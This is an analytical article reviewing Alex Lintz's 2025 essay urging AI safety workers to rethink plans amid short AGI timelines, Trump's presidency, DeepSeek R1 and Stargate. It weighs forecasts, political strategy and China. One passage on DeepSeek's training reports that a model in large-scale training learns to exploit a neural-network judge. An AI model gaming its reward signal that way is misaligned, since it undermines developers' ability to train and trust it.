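# "The Game Board Has Been Flipped": Alex Lintz's 2025 call for AI safety workers to change their plans

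## What the post argues and what prompted it

*The Game Board has been Flipped* is an essay by Alex Lintz, who researches AI governance, or how governments and companies should steer the development of AI. He published it on 28 January 2025 on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He wrote it for people already working on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. He argued that seven developments in the previous few months had made many of their governance strategies obsolete, and probably some of their technical ones, so they should reconsider what they were working on.

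The urgency comes from Lintz's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most important cognitive work, could be only a few years away. He also thought artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at most such work, might follow within months or years.

Communications work comes first on Lintz's list of things he wants others to do, and his own background is in communications as well as research. His profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists him as an affiliate of the institute and co-founder of the AI Safety Communications Centre. Earlier, he ran workshops on AI safety and had a job at the Centre for the Governance of AI. On Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, his account shows a donation of $38,952 for "AI safety comms strategy & career transition support". He tried out the argument before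 posting it, and he thanks the people who read a draft or attended a workshop he held on the topic.

The EA Forum version had 399 points from readers' votes, according to a stored copy of the page. Two February 2025 posts that link to it had far fewer. One had 82 on LessWrong, and the other had 46 on LessWrong and 20 on the EA Forum. These votes measure approval only within the community whose plans Lintz was criticizing.

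### January 2025

Donald Trump took office on 20 January. He soon revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) describes as the presumed blueprint for American AI policy at home and abroad. (Trump had thus been president for eight days when Lintz posted. The machine-written abstract that one online bibliography attaches to Lintz (2025) calls his presidency "likely", which is wrong.)

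On 21 January, Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle, as Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*. Stargate is a private company for building data centers. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), it "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. Elon Musk publicly attacked the financing. Lintz was also wary of it, and stressed the word "intend" in a footnote to his post because the partners did not yet have the money.

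The other shock came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which released a model called R1 on the day of the inauguration. In *AI #100* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, said it was at least not crazy to call this the most important event of that day. A week later, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, apparently because investors concluded that good models might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia disagreed. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), the company praised R1 but pointed out that running such a model still takes large numbers of its processors. Lintz published his post on 28 January, the same day as the Fortune story, before anyone had had much time to work out what R1 meant.

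### What o1 and R1 are

R1 and OpenAI's o1 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer. In these steps, the model can split the problem up, catch a mistake or try another approach. Each step uses computing power when the model answers (inference compute) rather than during training. An operator can therefore spend more money to get better answers, either by letting the model work for longer or by having it attempt the same question many times and picking the best result.

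OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Having o1 attempt each problem 64 times and taking the consensus answer was enough to raise its score to 83%. When a separate scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, the score reached 93%. The full version of o1 followed the preview on 5 December, according to the explainer *Test-time compute*. By late January, test results for o3, a stronger successor, were already circulating, though OpenAI had not yet released it. The smaller o3-mini was due within weeks.

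OpenAI chose not to show users the raw reasoning of o1. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run R1. This makes R1 an open-weight model, though Lintz uses the looser term "open source". In the core part of the method, DeepSeek's researchers gave an existing language model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored every answer by fixed rules, checking a mathematical result against the known solution or running code against a set of tests, and added a reward for keeping to the required format. The researchers then subtracted the average score of the 16 answers from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

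The researchers did not show the model any human examples of good reasoning during this stage. The accuracy of this experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME in 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero had awkward tendencies, such as mixing English and Chinese in one line of thought, and the researchers added further rounds of training to produce R1.

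Lintz took DeepSeek's work to show that "anyone with a solid base model can now build an impressive reasoner", and inferred that a lead in algorithms is hard to keep. DeepSeek's paper supports this. It offers less support for his further claim that apparently "no brilliant insights are needed to achieve AGI". The training method depends on questions whose answers a program can check, and R1-Zero did poorly at general writing and open-ended questions. The researchers also avoided using a second neural network as judge in the reasoning stage, because they had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit such a judge. How to get the same gains on tasks without checkable answers was an open problem in January 2025. Lintz acknowledges this elsewhere in the post, where he is "less sure" about tasks such as good writing and calls long projects unsolved.

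### The seven developments

Lintz lists these, in this order:

1. Short timelines: many people who follow the field had moved their estimates of when AGI will arrive to less than five years.
2. The Trump presidency: much of the AI governance community had planned for a Democratic administration.
3. The o1 paradigm: inference compute had become a second way, beside larger training runs, to buy capability.
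4. DeepSeek: a Chinese company had reproduced that approach at far lower cost and explained how.
5. Stargate and data center spending: OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $500 billion over four years, and Microsoft $80 billion in 2025 alone.
6. Increased internal deployment: AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, would more often keep their best systems for their own use.
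7. Absence of safety from mainstream discussion: the major news stories about AI hardly mentioned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

These seven developments differ in kind, and some overlap. Trump's return, R1 and Stargate were undisputed public events. The shift to short timelines is a change of opinion that o1 and o3 helped cause, so listing it alongside them counts the same models twice. Increased internal deployment is a forecast. Lintz introduces it as "more speculative" and gives reasons to expect it, but by the end of the post he refers to a "trend" that might continue.

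### From developments to advice

For each development, Lintz describes what has changed and then draws "tentative implications". A separate passage combines several of them into a view of competition between the United States and China. The post ends with two lists, one of strategies that now look less likely to work and one of things to do.

Lintz argues that if more inference compute produces better answers, as in the o1 paradigm, people with money will get better answers than people without, and points to the $200 a month that OpenAI was charging for its top subscription. Funders might therefore subsidize access for researchers working on safety or governance. The post's final list accordingly advises investing in AI tools for such work and building organizations that can adopt new tools quickly. The higher cost of running reasoning models is also reassuring, because a lab that reached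 AGI might have the equivalent of tens or hundreds of thousands of top researchers working in parallel instead of millions, which could slow the step from AGI to ASI somewhat.

The list of weakened strategies has five entries:

- work with the European Union and the United Kingdom
- international agreements not designed with Trump in mind
- national legislation on the model of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024
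- appeals to the American left
- compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling access to advanced chips

The first four strategies on Lintz's list are weaker because of who won the election. Only compute governance is weaker for technical reasons, which are short timelines and DeepSeek's efficiency, and Lintz calls that a "small update" against what "remains a very important lever". Two of the political entries are also conditional: he would set aside appeals to the left "at least in the near-term", and he thinks European rules might matter again under a Democratic president after 2028. The opening claim that the developments together make many strategies obsolete is therefore considerably stronger than the list supports. The list also includes none of the technical strategies he says are probably obsolete.

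His positive advice is broader:

- He puts communications first, aimed at the general public or at right-leaning elites: demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior, media work, better stories about how things could go wrong, and a mass movement.
- He then recommends taking a job in a leading lab and, with a doubt attached, organizing inside labs for better safety measures.
- In politics he suggests networking with the Trump administration or joining it, writing policy proposals that suit its interests, and working out how to stop anyone from using advanced AI to seize power.
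- The remaining items are research on strategy, the adoption of AI tools, "wise" AI advisers for government, and high-risk investments that would pay off if AGI came soon.

Most of these follow from something earlier in the post. The case for lab jobs rests largely on the forecast about internal deployment, and the case for communications rests largely on the lack of press coverage. Nothing earlier leads up to the item on AI advisers. Lintz also concludes from his discussion of China that an international agreement is probably "far more important than we'd thought", yet nothing on his list of things to do is about pursuing one. One commenter asked whether the list was meant to be ranked and, if not, whether Lintz would rank it.

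### How sure Lintz is

Lintz becomes less confident as the argument proceeds. At the start, he sees "a good chance we're entering crunch time" and says that this "should absolutely affect your theory of change", meaning a person's account of how their work leads to the result they want. He labels the implications tentative in their heading and admits to several gaps in them. For example, he writes that he has not begun to understand the consequences if companies keep releasing open-weight models all the way to AGI. The only numerical odds he gives as predictions are for three American election results. He also uses a hypothetical 30% chance of AGI within four years to illustrate a point about priorities.

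Lintz warns that the two closing lists are "far more speculative" and that he has "yet to dive into them in any depth". He published them anyway to get the piece out quickly, and left the detail for "a later post".

That later post does not seem to have appeared. The two February 2025 posts that link back to the essay are on other subjects. One applies a model of how fast AI might take off, and the other questions claims about what powerful institutions believe. The recommendations therefore remain as Lintz first wrote them, mostly a line or two each. A reader who leaves a post in Brussels for a job at an AI lab is relying on the part of the argument he had not yet examined, while one who only follows the subtitle's advice to "rethink what you're doing" risks only a few days of thought and is relying on the part he held most firmly.

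## Short timelines as a reason to change plans

Lintz's advice to rethink one's work holds only if AGI has a serious chance of arriving within a few years and that chance is large enough to change what a person should do now. His post gives several pieces of evidence for the first condition but little more than a sentence and a footnote for the second.

### The forecasts behind the post

*The Game Board has been Flipped* begins by citing Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had both recently said they expected AGI within three years. Lintz adds that nearly everyone he knew or had heard of with longer timelines had shortened them to less than five years. His example is Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for detailed AI forecasts. Her median estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was now six to eight years away, at least five years sooner than she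 had thought in 2023. The median forecasts on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold were roughly 2030.

Lintz first described Cotra's estimate as one of "99% automation". After a comment, he changed the EA Forum version to say the jobs would be "automatable", though the LessWrong copy keeps the old wording. The correction matters because employers may take years to adopt a system that could already do a job.

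Even as corrected, Cotra's forecast points to 2031–2033, beyond the five years that Lintz calls short. The Metaculus figure is also weaker evidence of a recent change than it looks. According to his footnote, it stood at about 2040 until early 2023, then dropped to about 2033 and later to 2030, and he says neither site had moved dramatically in recent months. The only named forecasts well under five years came from two executives whose companies raise money on the promise of AGI.

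The newer evidence was technical. OpenAI's o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The score surprised Epoch, though Lintz notes that there was some controversy about it. He concluded that a shortage of data would probably not hold back progress on tasks with definite right answers, so the path to superhuman performance in coding, mathematics and many sciences was "clear". He did not extend this conclusion to tasks without definite right answers, which AGI would also have to do, so his best technical evidence supports a forecast about mathematics and code more than one about AGI.

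### An echo chamber?

One LessWrong commenter responded to Lintz's sentence about the people he knew by telling him, "You're in an echo chamber," and said those people had no very good reasons for their new views. This critic defined AGI as a system that changes the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. The critic thought a system that could only do tasks with quick, clear feedback might replace five or ten million workers, but not 500 million. A second commenter accepted the criticism for AGI as the critic defined it, but not for the looser definitions that other people use.

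The second commenter believed that AI already did a small version of everything the critic thought it could not do, and that each ability would grow with scale. The critic answered that a crude version of an ability may have little in common with the full one. They agreed to continue in private, so the thread ends unresolved.

The charge is partly fair. A survey of one's own acquaintances is poor evidence, and Lintz concedes that there is "certainly potential for groupthink". The forecast has since spread well beyond the forums. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. But Lintz also thanks a John Croxton for comments on his draft, so this report may not be fully independent of Lintz's circle.

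### Would a price war starve the labs?

Another LessWrong commenter thought DeepSeek's success should make timelines longer. The commenter argued that investors would stop funding new drugs if a company could copy a rival's drug and give it away. The commenter said AI labs faced the same problem, and that OpenAI had already cut its prices or offered more for the same price twice since DeepSeek released R1.

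The reply cited the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total spending rises. If the price of AI output falls to a tenth and customers buy 20 times as much, the labs' revenue doubles. The critic doubted that customers would buy that much more, arguing that unreliable answers, not high prices, were holding AI back. Someone then pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes long research reports and needs cheap computing to be practical. The critic agreed that it looked useful, predicted that it would account for little of ChatGPT's use, and promised to check back in a year.

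Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the episode in February 2025, found evidence for both sides. Cheaper models squeezed the profits of companies like OpenAI, which might then take longer to break even. But rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had jumped after DeepSeek released an earlier model in December, and the rise did not slow after R1. The week Nvidia's stock crashed, SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at nearly double its previous valuation.

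Lovely added that the big technology companies still planned large increases in their spending on AI and data centers that year. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen about tenfold a year for several years. Better models may explain this growth more than lower prices do, as the critic would expect, but the price war had not destroyed the industry.

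The worry about returns was reasonable, though. Lovely argued that cheap, interchangeable AI services could not justify the soaring valuations of unprofitable companies, and that DeepSeek had pushed profitability further away. If funding does shrink one day, the commenter will have been partly right about the cause, despite getting the timing wrong.

### How the forecasts have fared

People who changed plans in January 2025 because of short timelines soon saw many forecasters move to later dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts of roughly the same milestone. During 2025, Amodei, the Metaculus community and several well-known forecasters pushed their dates back, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved to an earlier one. Of those tracked, everyone who changed their forecast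 between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports shorter timelines. The group, known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid 2028. In its next update, the group judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

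That update also includes a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months. He puts the milestone at a 20-fold speedup, so the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about fourfold in spring 2026, while the evaluation group METR had measured speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered too low. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year. These forecasts also assume that only technical difficulty slows the work.

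A broader panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

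The panel did less well on the near future. It also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

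This fits a wider pattern in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio held for Altman's and Amodei's three-year forecasts, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2034. Shorter forecasts look less likely to come true. Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered about 6% likely.

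These results fit Lintz's distinction between fields with and without checkable answers, but they come mostly from the first kind. METR measured the fast gains on software tasks, and coding was one of the fields where Lintz saw a clear path. Even in coding, one AI Futures Project forecaster thinks that models' weaknesses in reasoning and in reliably doing what people intend could slow full automation while narrow technical skill keeps growing.

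The boundary may be moving. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The test used verifiable tasks, however, so it does not establish how well models judge research when nobody can check the answer.

### Is a 30% chance enough?

Lintz argues that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make preparing for it a top priority, though he does not claim that AGI is certain to come soon. His reasons are that this case comes first and that preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI arrives later. The second reason matters more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Plan A is designed for AGI within four years, while Plan B needs longer and is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it is finished.

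| Plan | Value if AGI is near (30%) | Value if AGI is far (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful only if AGI is near | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B, useful only if AGI is far | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |
| A, with some lasting use | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |

If plan A is worth nothing when AGI is far off, plan B has the higher expected value, 4.2 to 3, and the probability of AGI arriving soon would have to be above 37.5% for A to beat it. If A is still worth 3 when AGI is far off, A has the higher expected value, 5.1 to 4.2, and the probability only has to be above about 23%. At 30%, A ranks higher once its value in the longer case passes about 1.7. So Lintz's conclusion can hold at his 30%, but only for work that keeps enough of its value when AGI is late.

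Someone could give plan A lasting value by following it for four years and then moving to B if AGI has not arrived. In the example, this beats starting with B as long as B keeps at least 29% of its value when started late. Many jobs would keep that much, but some would not. Building up a safety research community in China, for instance, takes many years, and starting four years late could greatly reduce its value.

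Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most careful later treatment of the question. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates the probability of each scenario from the good a person could do in it. Preventing an AI takeover in the 2027 scenario is worth less if the future then goes badly for another reason, such as a small group seizing power. One person estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 29% better if full automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and another estimated 54%. On those figures, someone should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by that much more there than in the 2035 scenario.

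Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. It thinks donors probably do not, because money is hard to spend well quickly, and that they should plan for dates closer to 2035. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, Forethought tentatively favors 2045. It calls the note rough and admits that making the estimates on a different day could have changed which date came out best. Even so, dividing the advice by type of work is more useful than setting a single threshold for everyone.

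It also helps answer an objection on the EA Forum. One commenter joked that the real plan for someone with three years left was to go hiking in Patagonia, and advised people early in their careers to assume that AGI will not come. If AGI is near, a newcomer has little time to become senior enough to matter, so in the example plan A might be worth only 2 to a student, rather than 10. Plan B would then win even if A kept its lasting value of 3. This is a reason for students to give the near case less weight, but not to ignore it, and it doesn't apply to people already in senior positions.

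A whole community may also have reason to bet on a probability that would be too low for most institutions. In the debate around *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one contributor argued that a few hundred people with a few hundred million dollars a year could reasonably bet their time and money on a danger almost nobody else was working on. That argument weakens as more people and money enter the field.

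### What the argument recommends

Short timelines most directly affect plans that need several years, which Lintz says should be "heavily discounted". One example is protecting AI models at ASL-5, a very high security level on Anthropic's scale, if that is more than five years away. The size of the discount should depend on which forecast one accepts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after accounting for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. On that view, a plan that finishes in 2030 would need only a small discount. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of the coding milestone by January 2030. On that forecast, the same plan would be a poor bet if it has to finish before AI can take over such work.

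Unfinished research can still be useful, however. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could hand incomplete research agendas to AI systems that can continue them. Without such agendas, the choice of what to study would depend more on the AI's own judgment. In the example, this gives plan B some value when AGI is near, and B equals the stronger version of A once that value reaches 3. The argument applies to written research but to little else on Lintz's list, since an AI cannot take over, for example, a partly developed relationship with a senator's staff.

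Lintz also wanted more research on strategy, including how long the step from AGI to ASI might take. A February 2025 post that links to his essay attempted this, with his feedback. It updated Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, which treats progress as a product of computing power and better algorithms and lets AI speed up its own development. In the 2023 version, AI became able to automate the whole economy around 2040. Newer data showing that training inputs were growing about 12-fold a year, rather than 2.5-fold, moved this date to late 2034. The assumption that AI could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it to late 2028, and the average across scenarios was about 2030.

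The second change is based on a percentage that the post admits is hard to ground in evidence. The post's practical advice is more measured than Lintz's talk of "crunch time". Because the model has several years between AI's first large economic effects and full automation, the post recommends against desperate last-minute gambles and for preparing things like draft laws for when governments want them. It predicts that most of the jump in capability from AGI to ASI will take about a year.

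Adopting AI tools is the safest of the recommendations that rest on timelines, since good tools help whether AGI comes early or late. It has probably already been worthwhile for people who write software. There is less evidence that it helps with governance work, since METR's measurements and the estimates by Anthropic's staff both concern writing code. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* predicts that organizations will eventually be able to buy as much AI labor as they can afford, in any role that AI can fill, without hiring rounds. That would make money far more useful, but only late in the process.

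This bears on Lintz's last suggestion, high-risk investments that would pay "massive dividends" if AGI came soon, the scenario he most wanted to prepare for. But Forethought expects that in that scenario the AI safety community will already be fairly rich from its holdings in AI companies, and unable to spend most of the money in time. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* predicts billions of dollars in new donations as such holdings gain value, and describes knowing how to use them as the harder problem. More strategy research would help with that problem in a way that more investment gains would not.

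Lintz wanted these investments to pay out as long before AGI as possible, which means selling at the right time. Forethought points out that the bet looks worse if AGI arrives late, because a slump in the field could crash the leading companies' valuations or rivals could overtake them. Even a short fall can hurt an investor who needs cash. Nvidia lost nearly a fifth of its market value in the week Lintz posted, but by the time Lovely wrote in February it was down only 1% for the month. A safety organization that had to sell shares that week to pay salaries would have missed the recovery.

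## US politics, China and public communication

If AGI is only a few years away, it matters who will be in office when it arrives. Lintz saw "a solid chance" that this would be Trump. He concluded that plans made for a Democratic administration would fail, so he marked down four political strategies: work with the EU and the UK, agreements not designed for Trump, national laws like SB 1047, and appeals to the American left. The fifth strategy he marked down was compute governance. His case for public communication began instead with the near absence of existential risk in mainstream news.

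### Building Republican networks

Lintz thought many people in AI governance had either expected another Democratic president or planned for one because Democrats seemed more likely to regulate AI. He said these people had "few, if any, allies close to the administration", so they needed new contacts in Washington, proposals that suited Republican interests and a different audience. "Fox News is the new New York Times", he wrote. He suggested courting people like the podcaster Joe Rogan instead of the AI ethics community, which works on harms such as biased algorithms.

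Lintz's evidence about Trump was thin. He cited Trump's "promising comments" about ASI and his apparent concern about AI in an interview with the influencer Logan Paul. He also set a threat of 100% tariffs on Taiwanese chips against Trump's support for Stargate, but while tariffs might slow AI down, they do not show that a president worries about its dangers. Jon Askonas, a political scientist with good Republican contacts, had told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 that existential risk would not be a priority for the new administration.

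A February 2025 post that links to Lintz's essay explains why such signals are hard to interpret. Suppose Alice reports that a powerful institution agrees with her more than people realize. She may have inside information, but her biases and incentives may also distort what she hears and repeats. The author thinks these distortions are usually stronger when the report is of agreement rather than disagreement, and when the institution is more powerful. Anyone who followed Lintz's advice to network with the Trump administration would be in Alice's position.

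Lintz gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate. They won both, St. George reported in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (2026). They gained nine Senate seats, and ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) called their House majority the largest since 1990. One common score for such forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Lintz scores 0.09 on the House and 0.64 on the Senate, averaging 0.365, while someone who had said 50% for both would have scored 0.25. Two closely linked results cannot show that his odds were unreasonable, but they do show the risk of neglecting Democrats. He had partly guarded against that risk by suggesting that some of the community keep working with the left.

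Republicans still controlled Congress for the two years after Lintz wrote, so his near-term advice was sound. It will remain useful after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats and the two independents who sit with them will have 56. Overriding a veto by Trump would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. One LessWrong user suggested endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, a simpler rule that works whoever wins. In this user's experience, Republican staffers in 2025 were waiting to learn the administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

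### What moved the administration

In mid-2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opponents of the ban included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and the right-wing populists Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* also described growing unease about AI on the right. The Senate dropped the ban. Lintz was right that Republicans could become allies, but this coalition also needed people whose importance he had downgraded, and it formed to block legislation rather than to pass it.

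The administration changed course in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center had been Biden's AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained of "censorship and regulations". Platformer thought the new arrangement looked much like Biden's.

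On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name makes the accord sound more ambitious than it is, because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

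Lintz had seen "a reasonable chance we could convince Trump or other influential figures", and the accord is consistent with that, though he did not foresee what would persuade Trump. A LessWrong user attributes the accord to Trump's alarm at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. It is hard to tell how much outreach to Republicans contributed.

His doubts about national legislation have held up so far, since the accord is voluntary. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a much stronger plan that would require leading labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan goes further than SB 1047 did. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called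 it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The FRONTIER Act, a more modest bill, has a sponsor from each party.

States acted sooner. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* notes that the governors of California and New York both signed oversight laws but derailed stronger measures under pressure from technology donors. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that seeks to override state laws without a federal framework to replace them, according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*. Anyone who gave up on all legislation because of Lintz's doubts about national laws would have missed the laws that states were passing.

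They would also have missed an opening on the left. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI in the off-year elections of November 2025. In San Francisco, the congressional candidate Saikat Chakrabarti publicly asked why Anthropic had released a new model if it was so worried about alignment. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* quotes an observer who read this as an attempt to position himself to the left of a rival, Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, on AI safety. Lintz's warning about polarization applies here, because a candidate who wins votes by attacking AI companies gives the other party a reason to defend them.

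### Power grabs and AI advisers

Lintz also asked for ideas to stop lab leaders or politicians from using advanced AI to seize power, but he offered none. The request is in tension with his advice to help the administration take AI seriously, because a president who does so may want to control it. Amodei's proposed power to block training could stop a dangerous model, but a president could also use it against a company that had criticized him. A law granting that power would need something like court review or an independent regulator, and Republican proposals written mainly to please the White House are unlikely to include either.

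Lintz's suggestion that governments adopt "wise" AI advisers raises a similar problem. Officials would need a way to tell a wise adviser from a merely persuasive one, and he does not propose one. A lab that trained such an adviser would also gain influence over the people meant to regulate it.

### Europe and Britain

Lintz expected Trump to ignore European rules and thought the EU and the UK were already weakening them for fear of American retaliation. One EA Forum commenter argued instead that European law matters more if the United States does not regulate AI, because it may then be the only AI law. This argument relies on the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because that is easier than making a separate product for Europe.

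Another commenter replied that Anthropic had launched Claude in the EU months later than elsewhere, so labs might release their models there last. A third blamed that delay on data protection law and expected it to be a one-off. The first commenter did agree with Lintz about Britain, whose influence on AI comes largely from its relationship with Washington.

The EU did retreat, though fear of Trump was only part of the reason. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a turn toward deregulation, which supporters said was necessary to keep pace with American and Chinese companies. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the parts of the EU's AI Act that were not yet in force, and that Germany had concerns too. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* includes a passage about American diplomats in Brussels calling for a suspension. In November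 2025 the EU delayed key parts of the Act until 2027. The Observer's *Brussels relaxes AI rules as Trump plays up to tech titans* (2025) attributed the delay to fierce lobbying by big technology companies.

That delay mainly concerns AI in high-risk uses such as hiring. The provisions that matter most for existential risk are the Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models. These took effect in August 2025, and the Act as adopted lets the European Commission fine those companies from August 2026. There is also some evidence of a Brussels effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites an analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. These mentions do not show that labs train their models differently, but they are hard to reconcile with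 the idea that European law no longer matters.

Lintz could have made a stronger case from his own timelines. An EA Forum analysis lists five conditions for the Brussels effect and argues that EU rules on AI would not meet three of them if AI advanced very quickly. On that view, the value of work in Brussels depends on slower AI progress, whoever is president.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20. The United States is a G20 member, so the compact will need Trump's support to achieve much. To that extent, Lintz was right that agreements should be designed with Trump in mind.

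### How far behind is China?

Before DeepSeek released R1, Lintz had thought the United States was about two years ahead of China. He now put the gap at 3–12 months and advised readers to assume that China could steal the trained parameters of American models. Some safety plans have the leading American lab slow down near AGI and use its lead to make the system safe. A lab two years ahead could do this for a year and still be in front, but one six months ahead would fall behind halfway through, and after a theft it might have no lead. Lintz therefore thought an international agreement had become more important.

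The calculation depends on Chinese labs keeping their pace if American labs slow down, but a lab that mostly copies the leader would slow down too. Lintz did not know whether China could overtake the United States or would remain what he called a "fast-follower", and he doubted that anyone could settle this well enough to persuade decision-makers.

The same uncertainty appears in a later dispute on LessWrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accused the community of confidently underestimating China and never admitting it. One of the people criticized replied that DeepSeek's models did not advance the best available capabilities and were no evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI. Better evidence would be, for example, the state moving large amounts of computing power into national projects. The author answered that China had caught up, whatever its strategy. The two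 were partly arguing about different things. Good Chinese models show that the United States has little time to spare, but they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would agree to slow down.

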